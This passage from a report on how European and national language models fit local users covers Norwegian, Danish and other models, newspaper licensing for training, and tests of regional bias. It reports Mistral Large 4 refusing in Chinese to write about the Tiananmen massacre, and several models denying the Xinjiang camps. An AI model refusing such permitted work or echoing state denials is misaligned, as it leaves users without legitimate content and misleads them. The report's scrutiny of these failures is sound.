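The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for Bielik on those five groups' answers to 236 other survey questions, none about religion. Training took less than 15 minutes. The average misfit for the five groups fell by 16.8%, from about 3.1 to 2.6 steps on the ten-point scale. The next table shows the change for each country as a whole, calculated from the study's figures.

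| Groups from | Average misfit before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.6 steps | 2.5 steps |
| Slovakia | 2.2 steps | 2.0 steps |
| China | 1.6 steps | 2.3 steps |

The adapter had raised Bielik's answers for every group. Slovaks are about as religious as Americans on this question, so Bielik fitted them better too. But about half of Chinese respondents answer 1, and the misfit for the Chinese groups rose by an average of 50.2%. Across all 63 groups, the average misfit grew slightly. A similar attempt with the smaller Chinese model Qwen3 4B targeted the five Chinese groups it fitted worst, and the fit got worse for four of them.

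Czolgowski and Iyasele interpret Bielik's improvement on a question outside its training data as a sign that it had learned how these Americans think. A simpler explanation is that it had learned to give higher numbers, and a test with one question can't distinguish the two. The training also moved a Polish model towards American opinion, which is the opposite of what a European publisher would want. The same method could presumably move an American model towards Polish opinion, but they did not test this.

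The losses were easy to miss because the 58 groups that the researchers had not targeted showed no statistically significant change when taken together. Gains for Slovaks offset much of the loss for Chinese people. A newspaper that tuned a model on its typical subscriber's opinions could likewise make it fit younger or immigrant readers worse, and would find out only by testing each group separately.

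## National and European models

Several European countries have tried to do for a whole language what Bonnier News did for one publisher. A developer who trains a model from scratch chooses all the training text but needs an enormous amount of it. The usual alternative is to download a foreign model and continue its pre-training on local text, though the new model keeps much of what the original model learned. A US company can also add local data to its own model, but the country then has little say over the result.

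### Norway moves from training to adapting

NorwAI, the research centre that Thaulow chaired, first trained language models from scratch. It trained its 2023 models, which had up to 23 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens, about half a percent of the English web text NVIDIA listed for Nemotron. In 2024 it started adapting open models from Mistral and Meta. For its 2025 model, it further trained Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral, on 88 billion tokens, 51 billion of them Norwegian. This training text includes articles from Schibsted and transcripts from the public broadcaster NRK.

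Adapting an existing model takes about as much computing as training one from scratch on the same text. According to *NorwAI's Large Language Models*, the centre used 5,100 processor-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch and 4,600 to continue training Mistral's model of the same size. But the adapted model also benefited from the training Mistral had already done.

Results on NorEval, a collection of Norwegian benchmarks, show the strengths of each method. The table compares three models of about 7 billion parameters: Mistral's original, NorwAI's adaptation of it, and one trained from scratch on Norwegian text.

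| Skill | Mistral's original | NorwAI's adaptation | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian language | 23.4 | 47.2 | 53.2 |
| Translation | 57.5 | 73.2 | 69.7 |
| Following instructions | 11.6 | 37.7 | 14.9 |
| Norwegian and world knowledge | 43.5 | 39.5 | 25.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 47.1 | 37.1 | 22.3 |
| **Average of all nine skills** | 39.7 | 45.5 | 38.5 |

The model trained from scratch had the best command of Norwegian but scored lowest on knowledge. NorwAI's adaptation had the highest average of the eight models compared, but the French original scored higher on knowledge. This is surprising because Swedish news considerably raised the quiz score in Bonnier's results. One possible reason is that the knowledge category combines NRK's quiz questions with general science, so a loss in science could hide a gain in knowledge of Norway.

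Schibsted also ran a blind test in which evaluators rated summaries of 51 news articles on a scale of 1 to 5. Each article had one summary by a journalist, one by GPT-4 and one by NorwAI's 47-billion-parameter model, which got the highest average rating. This is encouraging for newsrooms, but summarizing requires little local knowledge because the facts are in the article. The model may also have learned Schibsted's style from the company's articles in its training data. However, it outscored the journalists too, which suggests that the ratings measured something other than closeness to what the newspapers normally print. NorwAI calls the results preliminary, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

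NorwAI has since changed direction again. In *A new NorLLM roadmap* (September 2025), NorwAI's director, Jon Atle Gulla, describes a gradual move away from general models towards fine-tuning for fields such as construction, health and finance.

### What newspapers and books add

In late 2023 Norwegian rights-holders asked the government for compensation if developers used their work. The government told the National Library to find out how much that work improves a model. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting experiment, which the library ran with two universities under the name Mímir.

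The researchers assembled two collections. The *base* collection had 40 billion words from the web, Wikipedia, government reports and other sources outside the publishers' control. The *extended* collection added copyrighted books and newspapers, and enough extra foreign text to keep the balance of languages, for a total of 82 billion words. On each collection, they trained one 7-billion-parameter model from scratch and another starting from Mistral 7B. Each of the four models processed the same amount of text, about 256 billion tokens, so they went through the base collection roughly three times and the extended one twice.

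To separate the effects of different kinds of writing, the researchers trained nine copies of the from-scratch base model for another 10,000 steps, each on a different subset. They also made an instruction-tuned version of each of the four main models. Training all 17 models took 270,000 processor-hours. The table gives the average percentage change from the base model's score across 28 Norwegian tasks, so a gain of 6.4% would raise a score of 50 to 53.2.

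| Text added to the base collection | Words in the added books and newspapers | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the extended collection | 26.1 billion | +6.7% |
| Nonfiction and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.4% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 billion | +5.5% |
| Nonfiction | 12.4 billion | +3.2% |
| Fiction | 5.3 billion | −1.4% |

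Training on newspapers alone produced nearly the whole gain. Some of that gain may come from extra training, because the models trained on subsets had 16% more training than the base model, and no control model was trained on ordinary text for those extra steps. The extra steps cannot explain everything, since the model trained on fiction had them too and got worse. Fiction did make the model's writing more varied, and none of the tasks tested storytelling.

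The gains nearly disappeared in the models built on Mistral 7B. Among these, the version trained without copyrighted books and newspapers even ranked first on world knowledge. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that additional text matters less to a model already trained on a great deal of it, or that Mistral's training data already included similar material. Since Norway now builds its models on foreign ones, the 6.4% figure is a poor guide to how much newspapers will improve them. Instruction tuning also narrowed the gap between the base and extended models.

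After seeing the results, some rights-holders objected to the release of the base models, which had been trained on about a billion words of newspaper text under an older agreement. The researchers removed those articles and trained replacements, which performed about as well. None of the 28 tasks tested the US default or compared the models' values with those of Norwegians, so the experiment measures Norwegian language and general ability much better than it measures regional fit.

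### Paying the newspapers

The Norwegian government decided to pay for the use of newspaper text, and in December 2025 the National Library signed a contract with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of authors and publishers. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library pays 45 million kroner a year, about €4 million, to train language models on the text of Norwegian newspapers. The contract excludes pictures, magazines and the specialised press. Publishers can withdraw their articles from future training, and neither side can normally end the contract before 2028. If the contract ends, models that the library has already released stay available.

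The publishers keep half the money and pass the rest to journalists who write. Greger (2026), in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*, reports that *Aftenposten*'s journalists will share about 450,000 kroner. A typical payment there would be 2,000 to 4,000 kroner, while some at small local papers could get nearly 10,000 because fewer colleagues share the money. The newest articles are worth the most to publishers, so for now the library can train only on text up to the end of 2024.

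The National Library of Norway (2026) released the first of the resulting models, called Borealis, in May. They come in five sizes up to 27 billion parameters, all based on Google's Gemma 3. The library used only a little of the licensed text, in about 10,000 tasks in which the model wrote a headline or an introduction to an article. It also trained an "open" version of each model on the same instruction data without those tasks, so comparing the two versions isolates the tasks' effect. The versions with the newspaper tasks did slightly better on some measures. The library expected larger differences only after pre-training on the articles themselves. It also acknowledged that Gemma remained strong on several general measures, and that NorMistral, another Norwegian family, remained very strong on some Sámi and translation tasks.

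The library also trained Borealis to behave as if a certain system prompt were always present, in order to make the models safer and more pleasant to use. This training slightly reduced performance. The same technique could presumably build in the assumption that the user lives in Norway, though the library does not mention trying this.

The next generation of models included newspaper articles in its pre-training data. NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, the documentation for a test version released in August 2026, lists 3.5 billion words of licensed newspaper text. The annual payment works out to about 13 kroner per thousand words. The library repeated text in Nynorsk, the less common of Norway's two written standards, ten times, which brought newspapers to 13% of the training mix. Newspapers may matter most for Nynorsk, since they supplied 29% of the distinct text in that standard.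 The documentation gives no test results, so it is not yet possible to say what the articles added.

Norway's national model is adapted from Gemma 4, an American model. The contract's preamble states that the technology giants have relied largely on unlawful use of copyrighted works, but another clause excludes what the starting model had already learned. The payment therefore covers only the training done for the Norwegian adaptation.

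The contract does not let the library train or distribute a specialised model that can deliver news services. The National Library of Norway (2026) explains that the licence also bars anyone without a separate agreement from using Borealis mainly to replace access to the licensed newspapers. The contract exempts participating publishers from one of the licence terms, apparently this one. A publisher could therefore build a newsroom tool on Borealis, but would have to do the journalistic training itself.

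Kopinor had also negotiated a contract for books, but the government's 2027 budget contains no money for it. In Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), the heads of three rights-holders' organisations argue that books would add complex reasoning, specialist knowledge and more varied language. They represent the people who would be paid, and the Mímir results give their argument little support. Adding nonfiction to newspapers raised the gain only from 6.4% to 6.5%.

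### Other countries' models

AI Sweden's *Unique language model expertise strengthens Swedish and European independence* (2025) describes GPT-SW3, released in autumn 2023, as the first large language model for the Nordic languages. Like NorwAI, AI Sweden later adapted a foreign model, the Llama version that Kunz tested. It is also one of the 20 partners in OpenEuroLLM, which aims to produce open models for all official EU languages and was still training them in November 2025. AI Sweden's head of language research, Magnus Sahlgren, says that openness about training data helps users trust that a model is adapted to European values. Openness makes this adaptation easier to check but does not guarantee it.

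Swiss universities trained Apertus from scratch and released it in September 2025, with up to 70 billion parameters and fully documented training data. The Dutch research organisation TNO and its partners also chose to train GPT-NL from scratch, and designed it to use only lawfully obtained text. Dutch news publishers agreed in 2025 to contribute articles.

Denmark's newest model is called Mimir, like the Norwegian experiment, but is unrelated to it. It has only 1 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Danish makes up about 22% of its training data, and translation to and from Danish another 5%. *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models* (Lundgreen, 2026) reports that it scores about as well in Danish on the EuroEval benchmarks as an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. The developers trained it on specific tasks, such as summarising texts and finding errors,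 which may raise its scores on benchmarks with similar tasks. A model this small can store few facts about Danish municipalities. Lundgreen reports no test of the values it expresses or the country it assumes by default.

Lex.llm, another Danish project, addresses regional fit more directly. Aarhus University and Denmark's national encyclopaedia are building an assistant meant to reflect Danish history and values, and editors and learners are taking part in its development. According to Center for Humanities Computing's *Lex.llm*, the project runs from 2025 to 2028 and is intended to combine fine-tuning with retrieval from the encyclopaedia. The project team has announced a user evaluation but no results.

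### A French model answers in Chinese

Models developed in Europe can still give answers that don't reflect European views. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) tested models from European companies and institutions on subjects sensitive for Beijing, collecting 4,409 answers in late October. When asked in Chinese, Mistral Medium denied in 69 of 70 answers that there were internment camps in Xinjiang, but it never did so in French or English. American models denied it in 2 of 138 answers. Mistral's newer flagship, Large 4, refused in Chinese to write a tribute or a poster about the Tiananmen massacre, sometimes citing Chinese law.

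The Chinese result is too lopsided to be chance, but the French and English results rest on only 10 answers, none of which were denials. A model that denied the camps 26% of the time would still produce no denials in ten independent answers with probability $(1-0.26)^{10}$, or about 5%, so the true rate in French or English could be well above zero. The 70 Chinese answers may also be repetitions of a few questions, in which case the result would apply mainly to those questions rather than to Chinese history in general. Mendès France used Mistral's programming interface, so the company's own app might answer differently, especially if it searches the web.

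The most likely cause is Chinese text in Mistral's training data that repeats the government's position, but the test did not examine the model's training. The American models show that a developer can avoid the problem. Few people in France use a chatbot in Chinese, though a newsroom's foreign desk might when working with Chinese sources.

The results for Amália, the Portuguese state's model, matter more for Europeans because they include a European language. Amália answered "no" to questions about the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the shootings of 1989 in 9 of 12 cases in Portuguese, 6 of 12 in English and 11 of 12 in Chinese. EuroLLM, the European model on which Amália is based, never did so in 36 answers. Amália's developers had used DeepSeek to generate some of its safety examples and an Alibaba tool to filter them. Mendès France concludes that Amália's further development introduced the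 denials. This is convincing, but only retraining Amália without those examples could confirm that they caused the denials. A publisher that uses another company's model to write its training examples takes a similar risk.

A Danish review, DataEthics' *Are you all for European Values, Chose a European AI Service*, is more reassuring. It finds that European models reflect European values, such as privacy, welfare and sustainability, while American models put more weight on free speech and growth. The reviewer asked six models, including Apertus, Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek, what values models from each region reflect, so the answers show how their training data describes such models. The American and Chinese models described European models in much the same terms as the European ones did, which suggests that all six were repeating a common stereotype.

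Mendès France's method is better because it records how a model behaves, but it covers a narrow range of subjects and does not measure how well Mistral's values match those of French people. Its results and the largely American values of Chinese models both show that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to a model's values.

### How American companies adapt their products

American companies also want their products to suit Europeans. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its models on public posts and comments by adults in the EU, and on their questions to its assistant. It said this would help the models reflect European cultures, languages and history. Users can object to the use of their posts. Such posts contain dialect, jokes and local references that rarely appear in newspapers, but also many errors. Meta does not appear to have published a test of whether this training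 improved its models' answers.

OpenAI works with governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme, which began in May 2025. The programme offers help with building data centres and a version of ChatGPT adapted to a country's language and needs. In July 2025 the company announced a data centre in Narvik, northern Norway. Local hosting may help with data protection, but a model's answers will stay the same unless someone also changes its training or instructions.

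A country that accepts such an offer gets a much stronger model than it could build, but the company still decides how to train it. Norwegian officials could ask OpenAI to make ChatGPT assume Norwegian law for Norwegian users, but they could not inspect the training examples that shaped its advice on family quarrels. By contrast, the instruction data for the open version of Borealis is public.

### Control and capability

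A newsroom that downloads a model can keep confidential notes on its own machines, and the model doesn't change until the newsroom replaces it. But Borealis depends on Google continuing to release Gemma, and a Norwegian model that stays on an old version will fall behind.

The cost per request depends on how much the newsroom uses the model. Borealis is free to download, but someone has to run it. NorwAI's 24-billion-parameter model needs 64 to 80 gigabytes of graphics memory, roughly one high-end processor. At about $3 an hour, running it constantly costs about $2,200 a month, whether or not anyone uses it. A large publisher can spread that cost over thousands of requests a day, while a small local paper would probably spend less by paying per request for an American model.

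No European model matches the strongest American ones. Mistral announced Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October 2026 and says it clearly outperforms every other open model from Europe or the United States. But according to LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026), it cannot compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and is expensive to run. The national models are far smaller.

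Sigma2, the state-owned company that supplies the computing, concedes the gap in size in *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026), but argues that a model refined for a well-defined field can beat a much larger one there. The best Norwegian evidence for this is the Schibsted summary test, where the larger model was GPT-4. The argument is most plausible for headlines, summaries and Nynorsk, where the article supplies the facts and the model mainly has to write well. It is weaker for investigating a company's accounts or checking a legal argument, where a reporter needs the most capable model available.

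Sigma2's chief executive opened the launch in August with the example of a ninth-grader who would soon ask a chatbot for homework help and should get an answer that fits Norwegian schools. This was also one of Thaulow's reasons for wanting a Norwegian model. But the training data for Borealis 2 stops at 1 January 2025. If the curriculum or the prime minister has changed since then, both the pupil's chatbot and an American one would need current documents in the prompt.
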